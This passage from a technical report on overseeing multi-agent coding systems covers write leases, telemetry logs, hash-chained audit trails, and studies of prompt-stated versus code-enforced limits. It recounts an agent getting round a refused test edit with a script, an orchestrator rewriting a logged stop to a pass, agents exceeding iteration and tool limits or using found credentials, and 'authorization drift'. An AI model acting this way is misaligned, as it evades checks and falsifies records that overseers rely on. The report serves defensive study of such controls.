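An agent can also conflict with an earlier copy of itself. Suppose the frontend agent stops responding, and the harness starts a replacement in the same worktree. Ten minutes later, the original resumes its edit.

Claim Plane allows only one writer per worktree and gives it a lease, which is permission to write that expires unless the writer keeps it active. Each new lease comes with a fencing token, a number higher than every earlier one. If the original agent had token 7 and its replacement has token 8, Claim Plane rejects anything that arrives with token 7, even if the original agent hasn't noticed that it lost its lease. An operating-system lock also prevents two copies of Claim Plane from managing the same worktree.

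To check all this, Claim Plane uses a broker, a program that reads and writes files on the agents' behalf. The broker treats writing, deleting and renaming as separate rights, which would help with the modify/delete conflicts in the pull-request study. It also records the state of the files after each change, so it can detect changes that bypass the broker.

Nikolaev's safety proposition states that no change outside an agent's current committed operations can be accepted. It rests on four assumptions:

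- Every change to the files that Claim Plane governs goes through the broker.
- Each admission is a single indivisible transaction.
- The system enforces the worktree lock and the fencing tokens.
- A final check examines the files that the broker recorded.

The broker assumption is the hardest to meet, because an agent with a shell can bypass the broker unless a sandbox prevents it. The prototype's strict version relies on Linux for the sandbox, and its guarantee is weaker on macOS. If a harness offers no hooks before tool calls, Claim Plane can only inspect the changes afterwards.

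Even when all four assumptions hold, the proposition guarantees only that agents stay within their claims, not that those claims are correct or that the combined program works.

### What six pairs could show

Nikolaev first tried the prototype on six pairs of CooperBench features, three that the benchmark labels conflicting and three it labels clean. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the intents and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. The test compared four arrangements, including "static" Claim Plane, which treats every declared operation as committed from the start, and "dynamic" Claim Plane, which uses contingent operations and promotion.

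| Arrangement | Both features worked | Changes combined successfully | Pairs run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no reservations | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, static | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, dynamic | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always in sequence | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Static Claim Plane solved all six pairs and the arrangement in the last row solved four, although both ran every pair in sequence. The two extra successes are probably luck. Each arrangement had only one run per pair, with a single random seed, and a test in which luck can account for two pairs out of six can't rank the arrangements.

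The test also gave the agents code from the places that the benchmark's own solutions change, so they didn't have to find those places themselves, as they would in practice. Nikolaev presents the results only as a sign that the mechanisms run. The dynamic version made seven successful promotions and stopped two attempts because an agent tried to write outside its intent.

### Narrow claims and parallel speed

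In August, a second paper with the same main title, *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), reported a larger test. Each arrangement had 90 runs (30 pairs with three seeds each), with the same models and the same help in finding the code.

| Arrangement | Both features worked | Conflicting pairs only | Clean pairs only | Run in sequence | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 134 s |
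| Static | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% | 188 s |
| Dynamic | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 172 s |
| Always in sequence | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% | 181 s |

Static Claim Plane no longer shows an advantage over running the agents one after another. It more than doubles the success rate of unrestricted parallel work, but only because it makes nearly every pair take turns, including in 42 of the 45 runs with clean pairs. Running the agents in sequence gave the same result slightly faster and cost about 2.5 cents per run, compared with 9.2 cents for static Claim Plane (including the cost of writing the intents).

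Dynamic Claim Plane was better at choosing which pairs to run in sequence. It ran the pair in sequence in 67% of the runs with conflicting pairs and 13% of those with clean pairs. But it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to write outside its intent. In 45 of those, the intent included the right file but not the right lines, as with the forgotten line 3 in the shop's schema.

Nikolaev doesn't want the software to widen a claim automatically when an agent's edit falls a few lines outside it, since that would change what the agent may do without anyone deciding to. Nikolaev instead proposes letting the agent request an amendment and continue if Claim Plane admits it, but this hasn't been tested. For now, narrow claims allow more parallel work but stop agents that need something unforeseen, while broad claims avoid those stops but make agents wait for each other.

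These numbers are uncertain. The 30 pairs come from only seven underlying tasks, and the 95% interval for static Claim Plane's gain over parallel work runs from 9.6 to 60.0 percentage points. The times are estimates because the test called the models one at a time.

Subramanian and colleagues estimated the same trade-off for whole projects by replaying the pull requests of 97 repositories. Running everything in sequence removed all overlap between files but increased the total time by a median of 167%. With perfect knowledge of which pull requests would share a file, the increase was 33%. A model that predicted the overlaps from what was known when each pull request opened removed a median of 92% of them and increased the total time by 65%. The replay assumes that agents would have made the same changes whatever the schedule, and shared files don't always lead to conflicts. But the gap between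 33% and 65% gives a rough idea of how much time is added by not knowing in advance where agents will write.

For one schema file, the shop can avoid most of that waiting without Claim Plane. The table can let only the backend agent write in `shared/`. The orchestrator has that agent add the fields for both features and merge this small change first. Both agents then work in parallel from the resulting commit, so the frontend agent waits only for the schema, not for all of the work on gift cards. If the frontend agent later needs another field, it has to ask for it and wait again.

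## Telemetry logs: recording which agent did what

If a pricing test in the shop changes overnight, the developers will want to know which agent changed it and whether the rules allowed the change. Git stores the change, but if all the agents commit under one account, it can't show which one made it. Git also never stores an edit that the harness refused. A telemetry log, which software writes while the agents run, can record both the agent behind each change and the refused edits.

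### Three records from the tax fix

In the tax example, the backend agent corrects `api/checkout.py` and then tries to change a test. Suppose the harness blocks edits to `tests/` but lets the agent run any Python command, and there is no sandbox. A useful log would contain these records:

```
{"seq": 41, "time": "10:05:12", "agent": "backend-7", "parent": "main",
 "role": "backend", "policy": "a91c", "tool": "Edit",
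 "arguments": {"old": "add_tax(add_tax(price, rate), rate)",
               "new": "add_tax(price, rate)"},
 "path": "api/checkout.py",
 "decision": "allow", "reason": "backend may write api/",
 "change": {"api/checkout.py": "5b20 -> c7e4"}}

{"seq": 42, "time": "10:06:03", "agent": "backend-7", "parent": "main",
 "role": "backend", "policy": "a91c", "tool": "Edit",
 "arguments": {"old": "144.00", "new": "120.00"},
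 "path": "tests/test_checkout.py",
 "decision": "refuse", "reason": "backend may not write tests/",
 "change": {}}

{"seq": 44, "time": "10:06:31", "agent": "backend-7", "parent": "main",
 "role": "backend", "policy": "a91c", "tool": "Bash",
 "arguments": {"command": "python api/fix_total.py"},
 "path": null,
 "decision": "allow", "reason": "backend may run Python",
 "change": {"tests/test_checkout.py": "9d03 -> 61fa"}}
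```

Record 43, omitted here, logs the script's creation. The request in record 44 doesn't mention a test, and the harness allowed it. Only the `change` field shows that the script made the edit the harness had refused 28 seconds earlier.

| Field | Contents | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `seq`, `time` | Position in the log, and the time | To put events in order and notice a missing record |
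| `agent` | One running agent | Two backend agents may be running at once |
| `parent` | The agent that started it | To find an edit that the reviewer ordered from another agent |
| `role`, `policy` | The role, and a fingerprint of the rules in force | The rules may have changed since |
| `tool`, `arguments` | The request | To see what the agent was trying to do |
| `path` | The file's true location | `tests/../api/checkout.py` is not a test |
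| `decision`, `reason` | The result of the check, and the rule behind it | To correct a rule that is too strict or too loose |
| `change` | Files that differ afterwards, with fingerprints of the old and new versions | A command can change files that it doesn't name |

To fill in `change`, a program has to compare the files before and after each call. If several agents share a working copy, as in the Bun port, the program may attribute one agent's edit to another that was running a command at the same time. Separate worktrees prevent most of these errors.

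Koch proposes a similar record for merges, which ties each decision to the exact commit and a fingerprint of the rules. Koch also distinguishes between permission to act, the action, its observed outcome and whether that outcome is acceptable. A permitted command may fail, or it may time out after changing half the files, so an "allow" doesn't show what happened.

### What Claude Code and Codex record

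Claude Code can export its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. A developer or administrator has to turn the export on. The events then cover most of the fields above, according to Anthropic, but with some gaps:

| Field | What Claude Code exports | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `agent_id`, since version 2.1.310 | Absent for the main session and for teammates that run in its process |
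| Parent | `parent_agent_id`, since the same version | Absent if the parent is the main session |
| Role | The agent's type, on its model requests and when it finishes | Reads "custom" for a developer's own agents unless detailed logging is on |
| Policy version | An optional fingerprint of the organization's managed settings | Covers only those settings |
| Arguments | The tool's input, with detailed logging on | Omits the end of any value longer than 512 characters |
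| Decision | "accept" or "reject" | None |
| Reason | A broad source, such as `config` or `hook` | Doesn't name the rule |
| Change | The commit, after a successful `git commit` with detailed logging on | Doesn't list the files that other commands changed |

Claude Code began identifying subagents only in a recent version. The parent field records the agent that started the subagent or last resumed it. If the reviewer restarts a finished backend agent with a message, the backend agent's later events list the reviewer as its parent. A message to an agent that is still running presumably leaves the field unchanged.

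Refused edits are the largest gap in the shop's logs. Detailed logging includes the text of a refused shell command, but the attributes Anthropic lists for a refused edit don't include the file's path. Record 42 would show only that the backend agent tried to edit some file and that a setting, rule or permission mode stopped it. For a few versions, Claude Code also exported an event that identified the kind of check and which settings the rule came from, but Anthropic removed that event in version 2.1.312.

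Other events can reveal limits that aren't working. Claude Code logs each hook at the start of a session, and later counts the hooks that failed without blocking anything. A team that relies on a hook could set an alert for any count above zero. When a subagent finishes, an event shows whether its definition came from the project or from the developer's own settings, so the team could tell if a personal `reviewer` ran in place of the shared one.

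With tracing on, the export also shows delegation as a tree. According to Anthropic, a subagent's model requests and tool calls appear under the parent agent's call that started the subagent. Tracing is still in beta, and field names may change.

Codex also has built-in OpenTelemetry export. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a third-party article from April, Codex logs every request to the model and every decision about a tool. It is unclear whether these events identify which subagent produced them. A team can find out by starting two subagents and checking whether their events have different identifiers.

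Even if both harnesses identify their agents, they may use different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for generative AI, which are meant to standardize these names, included `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.name` in 2025. Claude Code calls its event field `agent_id`, so software built to read `gen_ai.agent.id` needs the name translated.

### Filling the gaps with a hook

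A hook can record the path that Claude Code's refusal event omits, because it receives the tool's full input. Inside a subagent, it also receives the agent's identifier and type. Hooks run at fixed points instead of relying on the model to call them. Claude Code triggers the same hook events in the terminal, code editors, its desktop app and cloud sessions.

A hook that runs before the call can't record the final decision, because a permission rule may still refuse the call afterwards. But the hook and the exported events both include the call's `tool_use_id`, so the shop could have the hook record the agent and path, then use that ID to add the decision from the exported event.

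Neither source lists the files that `fix_total.py` changes, so the shop still needs a program that compares the files, or a broker such as Claim Plane's, which records their state after each change.

The shop should also send the log to another computer, because an agent with a shell may be able to delete a log file on the developer's machine. Claude Code also deletes its own session transcripts after 30 days by default.

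A project's settings can't turn the export on or redirect it, which prevents a hostile repository from collecting a developer's data. But the settings can turn it off, so an agent that can write to `.claude/settings.json` could stop the logging in later sessions. An administrator can prevent this by choosing the exporter in the managed settings.

### Records that depend on the agent

A hook records a tool call without relying on the model to report it. In Madatha's Rel(AI)Build, the trace of requirements and files instead depends on the agent, which has to run a command called `trace-update` to register each file it edits.

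A later check compares the trace with Git. In simplified form:

unreported files = files changed since the phase began − files registered under any requirement

A check based on Git is much harder to evade than one based on the agent's own report, but it has limits. An ordinary `git diff` leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git, and it is unclear whether Rel(AI)Build looks for them separately. The diff also misses a file that an agent changed and then restored. It compares only the files, so it doesn't identify which agent made a change.

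In Madatha's one published example, a project with 26 requirements, the final review found a requirement with code but no registered test. Rel(AI)Build blocked the merge until somebody registered one. So a missing entry can stop a merge, though this example involved a missing test rather than an unreported edit.

The trace is still useful because it records which requirement an edit was meant to meet, which a file comparison can't show. The shop could keep the trace as a record of the agent's stated reason and rely on the harness and Git for what happened.

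### Hash chains and altered records

Somebody, or an agent, may change a log after the fact. A hash function can help to detect this. It turns a record into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the record produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i*, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. The first record uses a fixed starting value.

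If someone changes record 42 from "refuse" to "allow", the record no longer matches *h₄₂*. If they recalculate *h₄₂*, then *h₄₃* no longer matches, because it depended on the old value. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every fingerprint from *h₄₂* to the end of the log.

Madatha describes Rel(AI)Build's audit log as hash-chained, but the verifier printed in the paper only checks each line in isolation. It removes the line's stored fingerprint, calculates a new one from the rest of the line and compares the two. This does not tie a line to the one before it, because none of the listed fields (time, action, user, working directory and details) holds the previous line's fingerprint. The appendices also use the term "hash-chained" but print no other verifier.

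The two methods would catch different alterations:

| Alteration | Printed verifier | Hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a record and leave its fingerprint alone | Caught | Caught |
| Change a record in the middle and recalculate only its fingerprint | Missed | Caught |
| Delete a record from the middle | Missed | Caught |
| Swap two records | Missed | Caught |
| Insert an invented record with a matching fingerprint of its own | Missed | Caught |
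| Delete the most recent records | Missed | Missed |
| Change a record and recalculate every fingerprint from there on | Missed | Missed |

The printed verifier would detect accidental damage or a careless edit, but not an agent's deletion of the record of its own refusal. Rel(AI)Build's actual code may link the lines, so a team that relies on it should delete a line from a copy of the log and see whether the verifier reports it.

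A hash chain can also catch the last two alterations if the shop regularly saves the latest fingerprint where agents can't write. If it saves one at 11:00, deleting or rewriting the 10:06 refusal after that will produce a mismatch. Records added after 11:00 stay unprotected until the next save.

### An audit trail that the orchestrator wrote

A hash chain can't correct a record that was false when it was written. This matters when an agent keeps the log, as in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, a November study by Abdo and Brom (2026). The preprint examines nine pieces of work in seven projects, including Python programs, books and the preprint itself. Abdo and Brom used Claude Code, almost always with Claude Opus 5, and completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

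Each task listed the files that an executor subagent could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator was supposed to do the following:

1. List every file in the project's output folder, with its size and the time it last changed.
2. Compare this with the list from the start of the round.
3. Check that a completed task had declared every file that differed.
4. Record the result, and stop work if a change was undeclared.

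These steps were instructions to the model, and no other software enforced them. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of the 247 checks it recorded, with these sources:

| Main source of the change | Checks flagged | Work stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronizes files with the cloud | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, working outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
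| The executor | 1 | 1 |

The executor mostly kept to its declared files. Its one flagged change was a set of cache files left by an unrequested syntax check. The orchestrator did more to weaken the controls. In one project it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the orchestrator continued to the next block. Separate software could have enforced the stop and kept the orchestrator from editing the log.

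Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had marked as clean. At least three times, the orchestrator took a new starting list after changes made outside the tasks, so later checks treated those changes as normal. The 11 flagged checks are therefore a lower limit on how often undeclared changes occurred.

The logs couldn't answer several other questions:

- The orchestrator saved file lists only for whole rounds, so nobody can repeat the 247 checks.
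- If one task declared a file, a later task in the same round could change it without causing a flag.
- The checks covered only the output folder. The executor also wrote files elsewhere, which only its own reports reveal.
- The researchers didn't run the workflow without its controls, so the executor's good record may have nothing to do with them.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code analyzed logs it had written, with no second human coder. The frequencies may not hold for other teams, but even one attempt to rewrite a logged stop shows why the agent being controlled shouldn't keep the log.

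### What zero refusals can mean

Suppose the shop's log contains no refused edits by the backend agent for a month. There are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent kept to its role | Compare the files it changed with the permissions table |
| The harness never offered it the tool | Look at the tools in its definition |
| It used a route that the log doesn't cover | Look for changed files that no record explains |
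| Someone counted Claude Code's `tool_result` events, which leave out refused calls | Count `tool_decision` events instead |
| The export or the check wasn't working | Request a forbidden edit on purpose and look for the refusal |

Some ways around permissions don't involve changing code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

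A log can also show zero refusals by chance when it covers only a few tasks. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a refusal, the true share of tasks with a refusal could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 60 tasks, that is 5%. This calculation covers only attempts that the log would have recorded.

A high count of refusals is ambiguous too. An agent that retries the same edit ten times produces ten refusals from one mistake, so counting the tasks and files involved is better. The rule may also be too narrow, as when Claim Plane stopped agents that had declared the right file but the wrong lines. The shop should read a few of the requests before deciding whether to change the agent's instructions or its permissions.

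### When a log limits the damage

In the tax example, 28 seconds passed between the refused edit and the script that got around the refusal. A developer who reads the log the next morning is too late to prevent the change. A hook could instead count refusals and, after a refused edit to `tests/`, block the agent's next command until the orchestrator has looked at the request. This would also interrupt agents after harmless mistakes, so the shop might reserve it for a few sensitive directories.

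The developers may still be able to undo the change the next morning, because the agent's branch hasn't been merged into the main branch. The `agent` and `parent` fields help them find everything else that this agent and its subagents changed. If a faulty rule caused the problem, they can use the `policy` field to find every edit made under it. But they can't recreate the old files from the fingerprints in the `change` field. Git can restore a committed version, but uncommitted work may be lost unless there is a backup.

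Once data has left the shop, the log can help explain what happened but can't get the data back. If an agent made a page send card numbers to a stranger's server, the shop could use the records to find out when the change went in and therefore which customers to warn. In that example, the frontend agent also had permission to make the edit, so an alert based on refusals would not have gone off.

Alerts also lose their value if most are false. In Abdo and Brom's study, the file synchronizer caused six of the 11 flags. In one project, after the synchronizer had stopped the work, the researchers told the orchestrator to resume without asking at each step. The shop could reduce these false alerts by excluding known temporary files and comparing file contents instead of dates.

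Someone also has to be responsible for reading log entries that don't stop the work. In four tasks of the same round, the executor noted that a chapter's text didn't refer to two of its figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the researchers noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

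## The same limit stated and enforced: what experiments found

The shop can see from its log how often its agents run into a limit, but not what they would have done if the limit had only been stated in a prompt. Finding out requires an experiment that gives agents the same task with the limit stated in the prompt and again with it enforced by code, and changes nothing else. Several studies from 2026 come close, but each also changed something else or measured something slightly different.

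### Sixty-seven iterations against a limit of 30

In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared stating a limit on how long an agent may work with enforcing it. The agents translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. An author agent translated files and a reviewer agent checked them, for at most five cycles. In each cycle, an agent could make only a limited number of requests to the model. The researchers call these requests iterations.

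The researchers ran this loop in two harnesses. Their own harness, CodeScribe, counts the iterations and ends the agent's turn at the limit, and no agent exceeded it. In Claude Code, the limit was stated only in the agents' prompts. The author agents there often exceeded it, and one reached 67 iterations when its limit was 30.

CodeScribe's perfect record follows from its design, since it simply stops sending requests. The result for Claude Code suggests that a model won't reliably stop at a number in its prompt, but much else differed between the two set-ups:

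| | CodeScribe | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping count | Every request includes the iteration number and the remaining budget | The agent apparently had to keep count itself |
| Shell | Two permitted programs | Unrestricted |
| After a forbidden call | The agent gets an error message | Nothing corrects the agent |
| What the reviewer learns | The harness's record of the author's tool calls | The author's own account |
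| Notes from earlier runs | None | One run of three had them |
| Runs | Eight, in August | Three, in September |
| What counts as an iteration | One request to the model | One message in the log |

The first row is probably the most important. An agent that has lost count isn't ignoring its limit, so showing the Claude Code agents the same counter would have been a fairer test. The last row could matter too, because if Claude Code records one reply as several messages, 67 overstates how far the agent went.

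Enforcing the limits didn't always make the work cheaper:

| Model | Limits in | Runs | Files completed per run | Cost per file | Tool calls per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Code | 3 | 12–15 | $0.95–1.07 | 25–30 |
| Opus 5 | Prompt | 2 | 13–15 | $1.18–1.88 | 24–40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Code | 2 | 3 | $1.94–2.09 | 130–148 |
| Sonnet 5 | Prompt | 1 | 3 | $1.12 | 40 |

Sonnet 5 often wrote shell commands that failed. Some failed because CodeScribe blocked them, and each blocked command used up an iteration. Blocking commands also didn't restrict the agents much, because Python was one of the two permitted programs. When CodeScribe blocked one agent's `awk` command, the agent did the same job with a line of Python.

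Dhruv and colleagues also report that a loop with enforced limits cost about a third as much per file as a larger team of agents working in parallel. Most of that saving seems to come from the simpler arrangement. In Claude Code, where both arrangements had their limits in the prompt, one run on the same 15 files cost $17.76 with the loop and $43.68 with the larger team.

### One shared workspace or several worktrees

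Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a different kind of limit. In their system, CAID, a manager agent divides a job among engineer agents, each in its own worktree, and merges their commits. They compared this with a version in which all the engineers shared one set of files. In the shared version, the manager assigned each engineer different files and warned them not to interfere with each other.

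The comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite asks agents to fill in the missing code of 16 Python libraries, and PaperBench asks them to reproduce the main results of research papers. The scores are out of 100:

| | One agent | Shared workspace, with instructions | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

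On PaperBench, the team in a shared workspace did worse than one agent. Geng and Neubig attribute this to the task. A Commit0 library already has files that the manager can assign, whereas on PaperBench the manager first has to work out from the paper what the program should look like. Telling agents to stay out of each other's files does little good before anyone knows which files there will be.

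The team in a shared workspace used slightly more iterations than the team with worktrees on both benchmarks, so extra iterations don't explain the worktree team's higher scores. But luck could explain some of the difference. On one Commit0 library, two runs of CAID scored 8.7% and 34.3%. A swing of that size in one library moves the average across 16 libraries by 1.6 points, so two such swings would cover the three-point gap between the teams on Commit0. Geng and Neubig report significance tests only for CAID against a single agent. The 7.8-point gap on PaperBench is harder to dismiss, although a language model gave those scores.

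The comparison with one agent is less even because the team with worktrees cost about four times as much on Commit0-Lite ($8.10 per library against $1.90) and twice as much on PaperBench. More work alone probably doesn't explain the team's advantage, since doubling the single agent's iteration limit barely helped and lowered its PaperBench score.

The study is evidence for separating agents' working copies but not for enforcing roles, because CAID still relied on an instruction to keep engineer agents from committing changes to certain shared files.

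### Hiding tools from the model

*Prompts Don't Protect*, a single-author preprint (Uppala, 2026), compares stated and enforced limits more directly for tool permissions. Agents called unauthorized tools in 48.5–68.5% of cases with no guidance, in 4.0–37.0% with a list of permitted tools in the prompt, and in 0% when software filtered the other tools out. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites these results but mislabels the first condition "prompt-only control". The mistake is understandable, because the preprint's abstract also describes those models as having had instructions, which contradicts its account of the method.

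Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and analytics, and wrote 200 tasks to tempt an agent into using a tool from the wrong service. In one task, an analytics agent reads that the user is the chief financial officer, who orders it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Other tools filtered out |
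|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped two of the models a great deal and Qwen only a little. Llama followed the list best, which the models' general ability would not have predicted.

The zeros don't depend on the models. A proxy stands between the agent and the registry, and looks up which kinds of tool the agent's role permits. It then applies two rules:

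1. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only the permitted ones.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the name again and refuses any tool that isn't permitted, in case the model has invented the name or found it in a planted instruction.

An agent can call only the tools it is offered, and it is offered only permitted tools, so no model can make an unauthorized call. The 200 tasks could have produced a count other than zero only if the proxy had a bug.

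The benchmark uses the same labels as the proxy to decide which calls are unauthorized, so the 0% result can't reveal a labeling mistake. If somebody had mislabeled the refund tool "analytics", the proxy would have offered it to the analytics agent, and the result would still have been 0%.

The middle column may exaggerate how badly the prompt works, because the models had to call a tool on every task and could not decline. In a second test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that none of their permitted tools could satisfy. Claude Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, both with the list in its prompt and with the filter. The requests differed from those in the first test, but the result suggests that the 11.5% was partly due to the forced choice.

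Llama did much worse in that test. Even with the filter, it called a tool for 71% of the requests, although every tool available to it was the wrong one. The filter ensures that an agent uses only permitted tools, but the agent can still use one when it makes no sense to.

Filtering had mixed effects on ordinary work. Llama handled 77.9% of 140 legitimate requests correctly with the list in its prompt and 82.1% with the filter, while Qwen's rate fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so Qwen's drop comes from how it chose among the remaining tools.

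### Removing fields from what a tool returns

Lee and Lee also ran a comparison, using data that an agent may use only in part. They study dataspaces, which are systems companies use to exchange data under contracts that software enforces. A contract might require removing certain fields from a record before an agent sees it.

The protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when the prompt stated the limit, and in none when code removed the fields from the tool's reply. Both results follow from the design, since an instruction in the prompt can only affect what the model does with data it has already received.

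In a separate group of seven cases, the protected values appeared outside the named fields, and the code let them through in all seven. In the shop, a filter that removes the `card_number` field from an order would miss a card number that the customer had typed into the delivery notes.

Software that enforced a different limit, by hiding tools from the agents, did little better than a rule in their prompt. In adversarial trials with live models, agents leaked data in 56 of 219 trials with the prompt rule and in 54 of 219 with the tools hidden. Presumably the agents needed the remaining tools for their work, and those tools returned the sensitive data.

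### A rules file and a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to test whether a rules file like CLAUDE.md can control coding agents. The study is a single-author preprint from November, but Dhuri published the hypotheses and the analysis code before running it. Three agents took part in the security tests: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each test gave the agent an ordinary job in a small repository and a forbidden way to make progress:

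| Test | The forbidden option |
|---|---|
| Refused request | The approved address returns an error, and the documentation mentions an old one marked "do not use" |
| Destructive request | The agent's own token doesn't work, but a more powerful one is in another file, and the documentation describes a destructive administrator's command |
| Planted instruction | Text in the project tells the agent to send its token to another address |
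| Planted package | A file recommends an invented package for a job that Python can do without it |

In the first three tests, the agent worked with an imitation web service. A gate, a filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, could sit in front of the service to block and log those requests. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, in each case both with and without the gate. A third group would have a neutral file of similar length and no gate.

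By mistake, Dhuri's script ran the agents with the rules file, and those with no file, only behind the gate. The study therefore has these results for the web service:

| File | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which the request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | Yes | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | No | 45 | 7 | 7 |
| None | No | Missing | | |
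| Rules file | No | Missing | | |

With the gate in place, agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every request. Without it, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused them in three of those. Of the runs with forbidden requests, OpenCode accounted for all five with the gate and six of the seven without it.

The two missing rows would have shown how often agents with the rules file cross a boundary when nothing stops them. With the gate in place, agents without the file made three attempts and agents with it made two, which is too few to answer the question. Dhuri's plan required at least 20 runs in each group before any verdict, and each test had only 15.

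The difference between 5 in 90 and 7 in 45 does not establish that the gate also discouraged attempts, because the agents had different files and the gate's error message named the gate, which could have changed what an agent tried next. The gate's own success is much less surprising, since Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could put them all on the gate's list.

Dhuri switched off the harnesses' permission prompts, and in Codex the sandbox as well, to test the file alone, so the rates also don't describe a normal installation. With the usual settings, some of the seven requests might have needed a developer's approval.

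One result favors the rules file, which told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task. In the test with the destructive request, the file seems to have made OpenCode use such credentials less often. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found. In one of the five runs with the file, it still sent an administrator's token to the forbidden address, but the gate blocked it, so no such token reached the service in any of those five runs.

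### Actions that nobody requested

The actions discussed so far could all be forbidden in advance. An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions, as when the shop's backend agent fixes the tax and then rewrites the discount rules.

Yan reports that deleting one sentence about scope raised unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. This figure comes from the Claude Code runs in an experiment that Rashidi describes. The experiment used 500 harmless scenarios, four agent products and six models, for about 7,500 runs. Rashidi points out that the agent had permission for every unrequested action, so an access-control system would have allowed them all. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey addresses this problem.

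The experiment can support two conclusions. Rashidi suspects that the agent reacts to the sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task, in which case a developer who forgets the sentence loses the protection. But removing the sentence also removes information. If the rest of the prompt doesn't make clear that, say, old log files should stay, an agent that deletes them may have misjudged the request rather than ignored it.

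On either reading, the written limit worked very well here. The 0.0% rate is far better than what stated limits achieved in Uppala's test or in the studies of role overstepping, perhaps because nothing in these scenarios tempted or pressured the agent to go further. A sentence about scope takes almost no effort to add, so the shop should include one in every task message.

Asking before continuing also seems to help. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions considerably more often than OpenHands, which asks the user before going on. (In SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, OpenHands with Gemini changed existing files more often than Claude Code did, so this ranking may not hold for other tasks.)

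### Authorization drift

An agent may take a series of reasonable actions and then one that nobody requested. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study agents that exceed their authorization because doing so seems useful, without an attacker telling them to. In their example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it was given is enough, but the agent also reads the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

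They describe an agent's authorization as a boundary with four parts:

*B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*)

*D* is the data the agent may use, *T* the tools, *S* the scope of the task and *H* the time for which it may continue. For a run with actions *a*₁ to *aₙ*, let *φ*(*aᵢ*, *B*) be 1 if action *aᵢ* crosses the boundary and 0 if it doesn't. The run counts as drift if

*φ*(*a*₁, *B*) + … + *φ*(*aₙ*, *B*) > 0

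A single violation is therefore enough for a run to count as drifted, and a longer run has more opportunities for one. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of overstepping at each step, it would drift in 46% of 12-step runs. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent that behaves well at nearly every step can still drift in a large share of its runs.

The benchmark has 648 tasks. Each can be done within the boundary, with some effort, and each offers a tempting shortcut outside it. Permitted tool calls return details that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, though they never tell the agent to take it. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

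| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted, but it also rarely finished a task, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the Qwen models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters drifted about equally often. Ministral completed the most tasks without drift, though it completed fewer tasks overall than the Qwen models.

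Most of the drift was avoidable. For 86.18% of the tasks, at least one of eight models had a run that succeeded without drift.

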